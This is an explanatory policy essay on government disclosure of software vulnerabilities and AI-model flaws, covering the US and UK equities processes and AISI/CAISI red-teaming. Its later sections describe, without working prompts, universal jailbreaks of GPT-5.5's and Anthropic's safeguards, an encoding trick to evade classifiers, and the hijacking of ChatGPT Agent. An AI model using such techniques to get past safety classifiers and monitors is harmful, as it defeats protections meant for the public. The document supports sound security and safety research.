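# Governments as finders of software vulnerabilities and AI flaws: whether they disclose or keep them

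## Software vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and what a government can do with them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. Companies, private researchers, criminals and governments all look for vulnerabilities. Some government agencies want them repaired, while others want to use them to get into foreign computers. Since 2023 governments have also employed people to look for flaws in AI models. Much of that work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. A government that finds either kind of flaw has to decide whether to tell the maker.

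Some states have a written procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software vulnerability or keep it secret. The United States made its procedure public in November 2017 and Britain followed a year later, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. There is no public equivalent for jailbreaks. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (June 2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to set up a standing process for them.

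Six public bodies do most of the finding and warning in the American and British cases:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence for the United States and also protects the government's national security systems.
- GCHQ is its British counterpart, and breaks into computers abroad as part of its job.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) belongs to GCHQ and works on the defense of British networks.
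- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a US civilian agency that passes warnings and patching advice to the public.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models. UK AISI gives its work on safeguards two purposes: to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, does similar testing for the American government.

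### BlueKeep, from report to attack

In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about a vulnerability in Remote Desktop Services, the part of Windows that lets someone operate a computer remotely. Researchers named it BlueKeep. According to Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Services Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2019), an attacker could send specially crafted requests to a vulnerable machine and run any code on it, without a password or any action by the user. The attacker could then install programs, delete data or create accounts with full rights.

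A software vulnerability that the vendor doesn't know about is called a zero-day, and no patch for it exists. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Remote Desktop Services on May 14, 2019. The company had seen no attacks using the flaw by then, but its *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) called the flaw "wormable", meaning malicious software could use it to spread from computer to computer without human help.

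A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. Microsoft's *A Reminder to Update Your Systems to Prevent a Worm* (2019) estimated that nearly one million computers connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable two weeks after the company released its patch. On June 4, NSA's *Patch Remote Desktop Services on Legacy Versions of Windows* (2019) urged administrators to install the fix and to turn off Remote Desktop Services where they did not need it. CISA's *NSA Releases Advisory on BlueKeep Vulnerability* (2019) repeated the warning the same day.

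Patches also help attackers, because anyone can compare the repaired code with the old code and see what changed. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in *Marcus Hutchins' Advice on BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (Crawley, 2019) that he had studied the flaw this way. On September 6 a public exploit, code that uses the vulnerability, appeared in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing network security. Crashes of the remote desktop service rose from 10 to 100 a day. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks, explained* (2019) reports that by October attackers were using the exploit to install coin miners, programs that make cryptocurrency on other people's machines. In early November Microsoft still knew of no verified BlueKeep attack with ransomware, and the worm it had feared had not appeared.

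Things had gone much worse two years earlier. Microsoft patched the flaws behind the EternalBlue exploit on March 14, 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On May 12, the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had had nearly 60 days to install the patch.

### Coordinated disclosure, and why governments are unusual finders

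In the BlueKeep case, the vendor received a private report and released a patch before the vulnerability was publicized. Security specialists call this order coordinated disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines it as a process in which the public learns of a vulnerability only after the vendor has been told and has had enough time to deal with it. An international standard, ISO 29147, sets out the practice, and the British government has adopted the same approach for the vulnerabilities it decides to disclose, according to Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*. Even with this delay, many users install the patch late, as the Windows cases show.

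Most finders who do not mean to break the law can do little with a vulnerability except report it or sell it, but an intelligence agency can also use it. *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees British surveillance, says that a vulnerability can harm the security of Britain and its allies, but can also help the intelligence services prevent a terrorist attack or identify people who sexually exploit children. The conflict has no technical solution, because an intelligence target and a hospital may well run the same version of Windows, and a patch goes to both.

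When GCHQ published its procedure in 2018, NCSC said that it and GCHQ do not disclose every vulnerability they find, because "retaining" one sometimes serves national security better. Ian Levy, then NCSC's technical director, said that the default was to disclose unless there was an overriding intelligence case or a risk that disclosure would itself make users less safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* reported his explanation.

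An intelligence agency would have had strong reason to keep the Windows flaw BlueKeep secret. The computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver called it the sort of "god mode" exploit that intelligence agencies prize, and Microsoft thought it serious enough to write patches for Windows XP and Server 2003, which it no longer supported. In *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Weaver (2019) offered three possible explanations for GCHQ's report to Microsoft. GCHQ may have found the flaw and simply passed it on, used it for a while and given it up after an adversary got hold of it, or caught an adversary using it.

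Weaver thought that all three stories reflected well on GCHQ, and that in its place he would keep a flaw only while it remained "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". That seems generous to the second story, in which every owner of an affected Windows machine would have been exposed for as long as GCHQ used the flaw, and their safety would have depended on the agency's own estimate of what its rivals knew. In all three stories, outsiders would see only a report followed by a patch, so a government's count of disclosed vulnerabilities is little guide to how many it used first, or for how long.

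### A jailbreak in GPT-5.5

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add further defenses around them. OpenAI did both to guard GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026, against misuse for hacking. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second, slower model checked the answers in those conversations and blocked the dangerous ones. OpenAI could also review, restrict or ban the accounts of people who kept trying to get such answers.

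Jailbreaks range from trivial to very serious. Some work for only one or a few forbidden requests, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new one for each question. CNAS gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text from the early days of ChatGPT that users could attach to almost any request.

AISI searched for a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. After six hours, its experts had an attack that drew forbidden answers to every malicious request in a test set supplied by OpenAI, including in sessions where the model works as an agent on a task with many steps. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that they worked because the version OpenAI sent back for checking had a configuration fault. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its public account of how it tested the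 model, describes all this in one short paragraph. OpenAI adds that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns, which were different attacks from AISI's.

As with BlueKeep, a government body found a flaw and told the maker privately, and the maker changed the product. The public record is much less detailed here. BlueKeep has a catalogue number, a list of affected versions and a patch that anyone can download and test, but outsiders cannot tell from the system card whether OpenAI fixed the flaw that AISI found.

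### The choices open to a government

A government that learns of a flaw has five main options, and it can combine them or move from one to another.

- It can disclose the flaw, which means telling the vendor or developer so that a fix can follow. The NCSC did this with BlueKeep and AISI did it with GPT-5.5.
- It can retain the flaw, keeping it secret from the maker, usually in order to use it. By Weaver's account the NSA told Microsoft about EternalBlue only once it was clear that the Shadow Brokers had a copy.
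- It can publish what it knows. The NSA's advisory on BlueKeep came after the patch and carried little risk. Publication before a fix exists warns users and attackers at the same moment.
- It can share the flaw with allies. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that the staff who examine vulnerabilities there discuss them with their colleagues at the NSA.
- It can restrict the product. In June 2026, after reports of a jailbreak in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public altogether. According to CNAS, no government had used export controls in this way against an AI model before.

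Some AI flaws would be more useful to a spy agency than others. A jailbreak gets forbidden help from somebody else's model, which is of little use to an agency with capable hackers and models of its own. A security hole in an AI agent can be more useful. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites on its user's behalf. The testers found two vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. This would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. Intelligence agencies also want that kind of access from ordinary software vulnerabilities. CAISI reported the flaws at once and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*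 (2025).

### How a jailbreak differs from a software vulnerability

Procedures for disclosing software flaws rest on assumptions that fit BlueKeep well. Jailbreaks strain them in four ways.

The same jailbreak may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas a Windows 7 machine either has the BlueKeep patch or lacks it. Cattell and colleagues write that machine-learning models "lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states", so a report about one has to meet a statistical threshold before it counts as a flaw. In their example, one unwanted message that gets through a spam filter is an expected error, but an easy and repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. Software exploits can also fail (the BlueKeep module crashed many of the machines it attacked), and CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was dangerous even though it worked only about half the time. The harder problem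 is measuring how severe a jailbreak is. Software vulnerabilities have a standard severity score, but Anthropic has pointed out that developers and governments have no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, in which case a government that tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. BlueKeep, by contrast, affected only certain versions of Windows, so a report to Microsoft reached everyone who could repair it. CNAS wants officials to try each reported jailbreak on models from across the industry, which makes sense only if some jailbreaks transfer. It is unclear how many do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that some of the universal jailbreaks government testers found in the company's systems depended on methods fitted to its own defenses. There is no obvious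 reason why those jailbreaks should work elsewhere.

The third difficulty is that AI flaws often have no clean patch. A programmer can usually repair a software mistake with a small change in one place, but a model's behavior comes from its training data, so no single line of code is at fault. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, describe a competition to protect image-recognition models against doctored pictures. The winning entry cut the model's accuracy from 79 to 62 percent, and the doctored pictures still fooled it more than half the time. That result is old and concerns a different kind of model, but chatbot developers report similar trouble. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* says that, to the company's knowledge, nobody has a fully robust deep-learning model in production. When government testers showed Anthropic a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by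 encoding them, the company rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards, because blocking that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

This matters for disclosure because telling the maker about a flaw does the most good when the maker can act on it. Lohn and Hoffman note that Britain does not disclose vulnerabilities in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", because it reasons that fixing one flaw in such a product does not make it more secure. They warn that applying the same logic to AI models could leave many more systems exposed without their users knowing.

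Hosted models do have one advantage over Windows, because the developer runs the copies that people use. A changed safeguard can reach all of them at once, and an attacker has no patch to take apart as Hutchins did. Open-weight models lack this advantage because anyone can download their parameters, and the developer cannot alter the copies already in use.

Government testers usually find jailbreaks with access that the developer gave them, whereas anyone with a copy of Windows can search it for flaws without Microsoft's permission. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased defenses, versions of the models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. OpenAI says that real attackers have none of these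 advantages and would find some of the failures AISI found much harder to reach. A flaw that takes this much help to find may stay secret for longer. But developers give the help voluntarily, and one that caught an institute keeping a flaw for a spy agency could stop.

So far, CAISI and AISI have reported flaws to the developers who gave them access under voluntary agreements. Intelligence agencies, which have long kept some software vulnerabilities for themselves, have published nothing comparable about AI. Will states disclose the AI flaws they find or keep them, and which should they do?

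## How governments decide whether to disclose a software vulnerability

Governments have a track record on software flaws but not yet on AI flaws, and the United States has published much about how it decides whether to disclose them. Its procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. An "equity" is an agency's stake in a flaw. For instance, the NSA may want to keep a flaw in a popular router secret so it can use it for spying, while the Department of Homeland Security wants it fixed because American hospitals own the same router. The White House published a revised VEP charter on November 15, 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, the White House was responding in part to allegations that attackers had exploited vulnerabilities the government had withheld.

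### The American procedure

The process covers vulnerabilities that are new and not yet public. An agency may have found the flaw itself or received it from a contractor or foreign partner. A review board then decides whether to disclose it. The board's members come from agencies with an offensive or defensive interest in software flaws, including the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command (the military's hacking force) and the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat, which receives and circulates submissions.

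Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* gives the steps as the first charter, written in 2010, set them out:

1. The agency that has found a zero-day sends the secretariat a description of it and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify every participating agency.
3. The agencies have five days to say whether disclosing or withholding the flaw would affect their own operations, offensive or defensive.
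4. The agency that found the flaw can call on experts to argue its side. If the agencies can't reach a consensus, the board votes.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so.
6. If the board decides to withhold, it looks at the flaw again every year until it chooses disclosure, or until the flaw becomes public or gets a patch some other way.

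When nobody objects, these deadlines add up to about thirteen working days from submission to disclosure. A disputed flaw can take longer.

The process is faster when someone else starts exploiting a flaw the government has kept. An agency that learns of such attacks by criminals or a foreign adversary must tell the secretariat, and the board's members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose the flaw. This protects users only if an American agency notices the attacks. The NSA is better placed than most to notice them, but attackers with a good zero-day take care to hide it, and some victims will already have been attacked by the time anyone notices.

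The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can limit how agencies may exploit the flaw, give the information only to selected organizations, or let the vendor find out by "indirect means", a phrase the charter does not explain. Presumably the board could warn the operators of a power grid without telling the software's maker. It is unclear whether officials would count this as a disclosure.

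The NSA's roles seem to conflict, since the agency finds flaws, argues for keeping some of them, votes on the outcome and handles the paperwork as secretariat. The secretariat role probably matters least, because every participating agency is supposed to be told of a submission within a day. An agency has much more power before it submits a flaw, because it alone knows the flaw exists and the process depends on it to come forward.

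### What the board weighs

Disclosure is the default under the 2017 charter. The board must put the public's interest and the security of critical systems first, unless intelligence agencies, police or the military have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The charter says disclosure serves the country best in the "vast majority of cases".

The board weighs four groups of considerations: defense; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and relations with foreign partners. One defensive factor, according to Zero Day, is whether the flaw puts critical infrastructure or the general public at risk.

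The board's method for turning all this into a decision is not public. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and used to be a senior security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for judging the risk from a flaw. Microsoft may know how many of its direct customers run a piece of vulnerable code, but it has a much harder time finding out how many other companies have built that code into medical devices, banking machines or parts of critical infrastructure. She questions how the federal government is supposed to make an estimate that vendors themselves struggle with.

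Her point probably favors keeping flaws secret. An agency that wants to use a vulnerability can name the target and describe the intelligence it expects to get. Those who argue for disclosure have to point to an unknown number of machines that someone might attack someday. The harm from those attacks could far outweigh the value of the intelligence and still be harder to present to a board.

Even a policy that favors disclosure can leave an agency a lot of room to keep vulnerabilities secret. In 2016 the Shadow Brokers revealed that the NSA had kept vulnerabilities in networking and security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Jason Healey (2022), a cyber-policy scholar at Columbia University, judged that the NSA had probably not broken the letter of President Obama's policy but had "almost certainly violated the president's intent". His best defense for keeping the Cisco flaw secret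 was that the NSA may have been watching its intelligence sources for signs that others knew about it, and been ready to tell Cisco if they did.

That would have offered some protection, but not much. An agency watching for rivals can miss them, and even after a warning to Cisco, every customer would still have had to install a patch when an attacker already had the flaw. The episode also predates the 2017 charter, and nobody outside the government can say whether the charter's firmer wording would have changed the outcome.

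### What can bypass the review

Some vulnerabilities are exempt from review, most importantly those that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. Sellers ask for such an agreement when they hope to sell the same flaw to other customers.

This exception is odd because the main argument for keeping a vulnerability is that nobody else is likely to have it, but the seller certainly has it and may be offering it to others. A flaw bought on these terms should be reviewed more closely than one the NSA's own researchers found. The exception also gives an agency that wants to avoid the board a reason to buy flaws instead of looking for them.

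The government's answer is that without the exception, some sellers would refuse to deal with American agencies, because a buyer that tells the software's vendor about a flaw makes it worthless to other buyers. The flaw would still be on the market, and the United States would know less about it. This seems right, but it explains why agencies sign the agreements without giving any reason to think that users are safer as a result.

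The same treatment applies to zero-days that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. An ally that shares a flaw may be using it in an operation, and would presumably stop sharing if Washington could pass the flaw to the vendor. So whether a foreign partner's vulnerability goes to the board depends on the terms under which the partner shared it.

Agencies have to report these excluded flaws to the board's chair, and all the members learn how many each agency has excluded. The public doesn't learn these numbers, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the exceptions cover only a few flaws or are the normal way the government gets its most useful vulnerabilities.

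### From secret charter to public policy

The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept its existence classified for four years. For most of that time it barely functioned. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, says that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the vulnerabilities it found. It did so internally and didn't bring them to the National Security Council, the president's forum for coordinating security policy. The other agencies bound by the charter did not follow it, and because the process was secret, no outsider could have noticed.

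The secrecy ended because of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a software library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw had been in the code since 2012, and security researchers found it in 2014. Bloomberg News then reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, denied this. It said the agencies had learned of the flaw when the public did and would have disclosed a flaw so severe. To support its denial, ODNI revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities and described it as "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities".

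Daniel explained the policy further in a White House blog post on April 28, 2014. The policy did not rule out keeping a flaw like Heartbleed secret. ODNI said officials would have disclosed Heartbleed had they known about it, but no rule required them to.

The text of the 2010 charter became public in 2016, after a lawsuit. Civil liberties groups complained that only government agencies took part in the decisions, that nobody on the board seemed to represent the public, and that no independent body checked the results. The board was supposed to write an annual report but did not have to show it to Congress.

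The 2017 revision dealt with some of this. It put the National Security Council in charge of overseeing the process and moved the emphasis from the government's interests toward the public's, but government agencies still made all the decisions.

Congress later required ODNI to give the House and Senate intelligence committees a classified report every year on how many vulnerabilities agencies submitted for review, how many they found but excluded, and how many they disclosed. ODNI must also produce an unclassified appendix with the number disclosed and the number later patched.

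That duty is the only part of the VEP written into law. A president can rewrite everything else, including the presumption in favor of disclosure, as long as the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day that the process was one of the few places where the White House could decide how much to favor defense over offense. Early in President Trump's second term, after the administration had promised more government hacking, Healey said he could easily imagine it reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it.

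### What the disclosure figures show

For years, the only figure officials gave the public was that they disclosed more than 90 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through review. This is hard to interpret without a total. At a 90 percent disclosure rate, the board would keep five flaws if it reviewed 50 and 100 if it reviewed 1,000.

Senator Ron Wyden published the first count of these disclosures as the Biden administration was ending, in a one-page document he had received from ODNI. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public through the process in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were first-time submissions and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years.

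The board had reviewed each of those ten before and decided to keep it, so about a quarter of the year's disclosures were flaws that the government had already held back and perhaps used. Moussouris reasonably infers that at each earlier review, the board must have decided that the risk hadn't grown enough to make agencies stop using them.

The appendix doesn't explain the change in 2023. Perhaps attackers had found some of the flaws, or perhaps agencies had stopped needing them. The reason matters for judging whether retention is safe. It would be mildly reassuring if agencies gave up the ten flaws because they were no longer useful, but if they did so because foreign hackers had them, the board was wrong ten times about how long a secret would last.

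The count also doesn't show how long the government had kept the vulnerabilities. Zero Day cites a 2017 study in which the research organization RAND examined vulnerabilities that a private seller had made available to the US government. These generally lasted seven years or more before somebody told the vendor or the vendor removed them by accident. If the government's own vulnerabilities last as long, the board could have reviewed some half a dozen times.

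The number of flaws the board kept in 2023 is also missing. As a rough guess, if the 90 percent figure still held that year, 39 disclosures would imply about 43 decisions and no more than four flaws kept. This fits Healey's estimate, made before the Shadow Brokers leaks, that the government probably kept fewer than ten zero-days a year.

Healey also estimated the total number of flaws the NSA held. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reports that he told the Defcon hacker conference the agency probably had dozens of exploitable flaws, though he had expected hundreds. He based the estimate on interviews, public documents and budget information, and had "moderate confidence" in it.

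These estimates deserve some weight, but not much. They agree, but the public documents Healey used probably included the same official claims about disclosure, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. His estimate of the store of vulnerabilities is also ten years old.

The ten reconsidered flaws are also a little hard to reconcile with the official account. If the government keeps only four new flaws a year, the ten it disclosed in 2023 were two and a half years' worth. The board may have been clearing a backlog, or agencies may have been keeping more flaws than the percentage suggested. To judge which is more likely, one would need to know how many flaws the government held at the start of the year, since ten would be a large share of fifty but a small share of several hundred.

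The percentage covers only flaws that went through review, which excludes vulnerabilities bought under non-disclosure agreements. An agency could disclose nine-tenths of what it submits and still hold a much larger collection that it bought. The percentage also gives a trivial bug the same weight as a flaw like BlueKeep.

The law requires a count of how many disclosed flaws were later patched. ODNI reports this number as unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. This is strange, since the point of telling a vendor about a flaw is to get it fixed, and vendors announce most patches publicly, so an agency could easily check many of the flaws it reported.

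ODNI should have produced such appendices going back to 2018, but by early 2025 it had made only the one for 2023 available, and it doesn't seem to have released a later count. An aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the classified versions don't give Congress enough information for proper oversight either. The aide said the public can't tell how many decisions are unanimous, how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many cases end in an appeal.

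In one publicly known case, the NSA told Microsoft in 2020 about CVE-2020-0601, a severe flaw in Windows, and won praise for a change of culture. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* is more critical, arguing that competing offensive and defensive interests make the process very hard to carry out. The praise was fair for that flaw, but one well-chosen disclosure can't show what the agency does with the other flaws it finds.

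### Britain's equities process

Under GCHQ's 2018 document, quoted by Tech Monitor, the agency may keep a flaw only if there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit" in doing so. This test sounds much like the American one, and the main difference is who runs the process.

Analysts at GCHQ or elsewhere in government come across vulnerabilities in the course of their work. A technical panel, with experts from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, looks at the vulnerabilities first. The GCHQ Equity Board is above the panel and brings in other departments "as required". A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs the board. An oversight committee checks that everyone has followed the procedure and advises the NCSC's chief executive, who also chairs the committee, on cases that the board passes up.

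ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* describes a process in which every decision needs three approvals. GCHQ's own wording suggests that only the harder cases reach the highest level of review.

In Britain the defenders usually hold the chair, whereas in the United States the NSA runs the secretariat. But the NCSC's chief executive is part of GCHQ, which may want to use the flaw. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication of the process but complained that the decision-makers seemed to come almost entirely from the intelligence community. It also noted that GCHQ had not named the other departments that might sit on the Equity Board. The American board does give permanent seats to departments such as Energy and State, whose main work isn't intelligence.

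Levy, of the NCSC, argued that making the NCSC independent would make things worse, Infosecurity Magazine reported. He said the intelligence agencies would still look for vulnerabilities, but the NCSC would be much less likely to see them or have a say. This is a good argument for including defenders in disclosure decisions. It doesn't show that so few people from outside the intelligence world should take part, and Britain could add some without making the NCSC independent.

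Britain has been more specific than the United States about its reasons for keeping a flaw. Bailiwick Express, a Guernsey news site, lists four:

- There is no way to fix it.
- The vendor no longer supports the product.
- The product's design is so poor that it can never be secure.
- There is an overriding intelligence need that GCHQ cannot meet in any other way.

Only the last of these is about spying, and it is fairly narrow. The need has to come from a current or near-future case, which should rule out keeping a flaw in case it proves useful someday. GCHQ reviews each retained flaw within a year, or sooner if new evidence turns up.

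The other three reasons rest on the idea that telling the vendor would do no good. That will sometimes be true, but Microsoft patched BlueKeep even in versions of Windows that it no longer supported. Until it asks, a government can't be sure that a vendor will refuse to fix an old product. GCHQ could also still use a flaw that it kept because nobody could repair it.

### Flaws that outsiders report

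People who report a vulnerability to the government usually expect it to help fix the flaw. Britain makes this a rule. The NCSC promises that anything reported to it "is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed", as quoted by Kevin Townsend in SecurityWeek. Without that promise, researchers would have to wonder whether GCHQ would also use the flaws they reported for hacking, and many would stop reporting them.

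Under an executive order, the White House has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that people find using AI. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, AI developers and critical infrastructure operators can take part voluntarily, and the clearinghouse checks reports, removes duplicates and passes the flaws to vendors through a platform that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure.

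Gold Eagle's stated purpose is to get flaws fixed, but the Department of War, which includes the NSA, manages it jointly with CISA and the Treasury. A company that hands over a list of unpatched flaws would have good reason to want a promise as clear as the NCSC's.

AI may also strain the equities process. If the board's workload in 2023 was close to the 43 decisions suggested above, it handled less than one new case a week. Officials in many agencies have to consider each case within five days, which can't work for thousands of flaws. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change because of the coming flood of AI-discovered vulnerabilities.

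### Who checks the decisions

When GCHQ published Britain's disclosure procedure in November 2018, it invited an outside body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to inspect how the procedure worked.

The Commissioner's staff made two visits in 2019, which IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes as introductory. After a detailed briefing from GCHQ, the inspectors recommended some changes to its decision-making and chose areas to examine more closely in 2020. The oversight had no basis in law at that stage, so GCHQ could in principle have withdrawn the invitation. Regulations that came into force on December 8, 2022 made it statutory, according to IPCO.

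An inspector who visits GCHQ can ask how officials reached a decision. The American system has no equivalent, and the reports that Congress must receive consist mostly of totals. However, American law requires the government to publish a number, whereas IPCO reported in 2018 only that GCHQ discloses "many" vulnerabilities.

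## How government AI institutes test models and report flaws

Developers usually invite government AI institutes to attack their models and expect to hear what the institutes find. In an equities process, by contrast, an agency already has a flaw and must decide what to do with it. AISI and CAISI test models under voluntary agreements. Neither has published anything like the VEP charter, which sets rules for what happens to each flaw.

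### The agreements

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave the institute access to both companies' new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Tech Monitor reported that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The plan involved telling developers about problems, but it was much looser than a duty to disclose every flaw.

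CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.) On the same day as the new agreements, UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft, which includes safeguard testing.

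NIST says the American agreements should lead companies to improve their products voluntarily and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and of the international competition in AI. These aims don't always require the same behavior, because a company has to know about a weakness to fix it, while officials can learn a great deal about a model without telling its developer anything.

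Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A test of whether a model could help with a weapon, for example, may involve comparing its answers with secret information. But the findings might also be secret, and the developer's engineers would then need security clearances to read them. NIST does not explain what CAISI would do in that case.

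### What a model can do, and what it should refuse to do

AISI and CAISI run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when it does not refuse, and safeguard tests, which measure how hard it is to get help that the model should refuse.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it gave both institutes a near-final version and another that refused fewer requests about hacking. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, CAISI's experts turned to the more compliant version when the other refused. AISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would have taken a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. AISI thought this might mean that GPT-5.5 could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once inside, but noted that the simulation lacked many features of real networks, including defensive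 tools.

Testing a model's hacking ability shows how serious a jailbreak would be, although the ability itself isn't a flaw the developer can patch, as the one in Windows was. A jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards is mostly an embarrassment if the model can barely write working malware, but it is a serious security problem if the model can sometimes take over a small company's network. An institute that tested only safeguards would have trouble telling a developer, or its own government, how worried to be.

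### What developers give the testers

Anthropic and OpenAI have given the institutes far more help than an outside attacker would get. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from one with no safeguards to one with the full set, so the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to progressively stronger defenses. The unprotected versions also helped them score harmful answers precisely, which matters because a jailbreak that produces vague or wrong answers is less dangerous than one that produces accurate, specific ones.

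Anthropic also let the testers see the scores from its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for harmful content. Ordinary users find out only whether a classifier has blocked a request, but testers who can see the score know whether a change of wording has brought the attack closer to succeeding. OpenAI gave AISI similar help with GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, this included the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, immediate feedback on how its classifiers had labeled each exchange, and the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer.

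Documents can be just as useful to testers. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, its internal reports on them, the specific requests it prohibits and the vulnerabilities it had already documented. This let the testers start where weaknesses seemed likely.

It also means that an institute can hold records of unrepaired flaws even if it has withheld nothing from the developer. Those records would be very useful to a spy agency that wanted to break an American company's safeguards, or to a foreign intelligence service that stole them. The companies presumably think better testing is worth this risk, and the results below suggest they're right. But a promise to report everything the testers find wouldn't address this danger, because it wouldn't restrict who else in government may read what the developer has handed over.

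### The work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. They met about once a week, and OpenAI built test versions based on what AISI had found. Anthropic says it had daily contact with government testers during critical phases of their work together.

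AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described configuration mistakes in OpenAI's products that let malicious content go in or come out without triggering the moderation system. These mistakes are much like ordinary software bugs, and OpenAI could fix them by changing the product. Other reports led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further.

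It is harder to know when training has fixed a problem. OpenAI tested its monitoring systems against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found, and improved the systems' performance on that set. This is sensible, but a classifier can get much better at recognizing known attacks and still miss a new one.

AISI concluded that OpenAI's full moderation system was substantially stronger by the end of the work. At that stage, developing a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI argues that an outsider who tried to develop one would therefore probably lose their account before they finished. The argument seems right for someone with a single account, but it is weaker for an organized group that can keep opening new ones. AISI did not face bans because OpenAI had switched them off for the tests.

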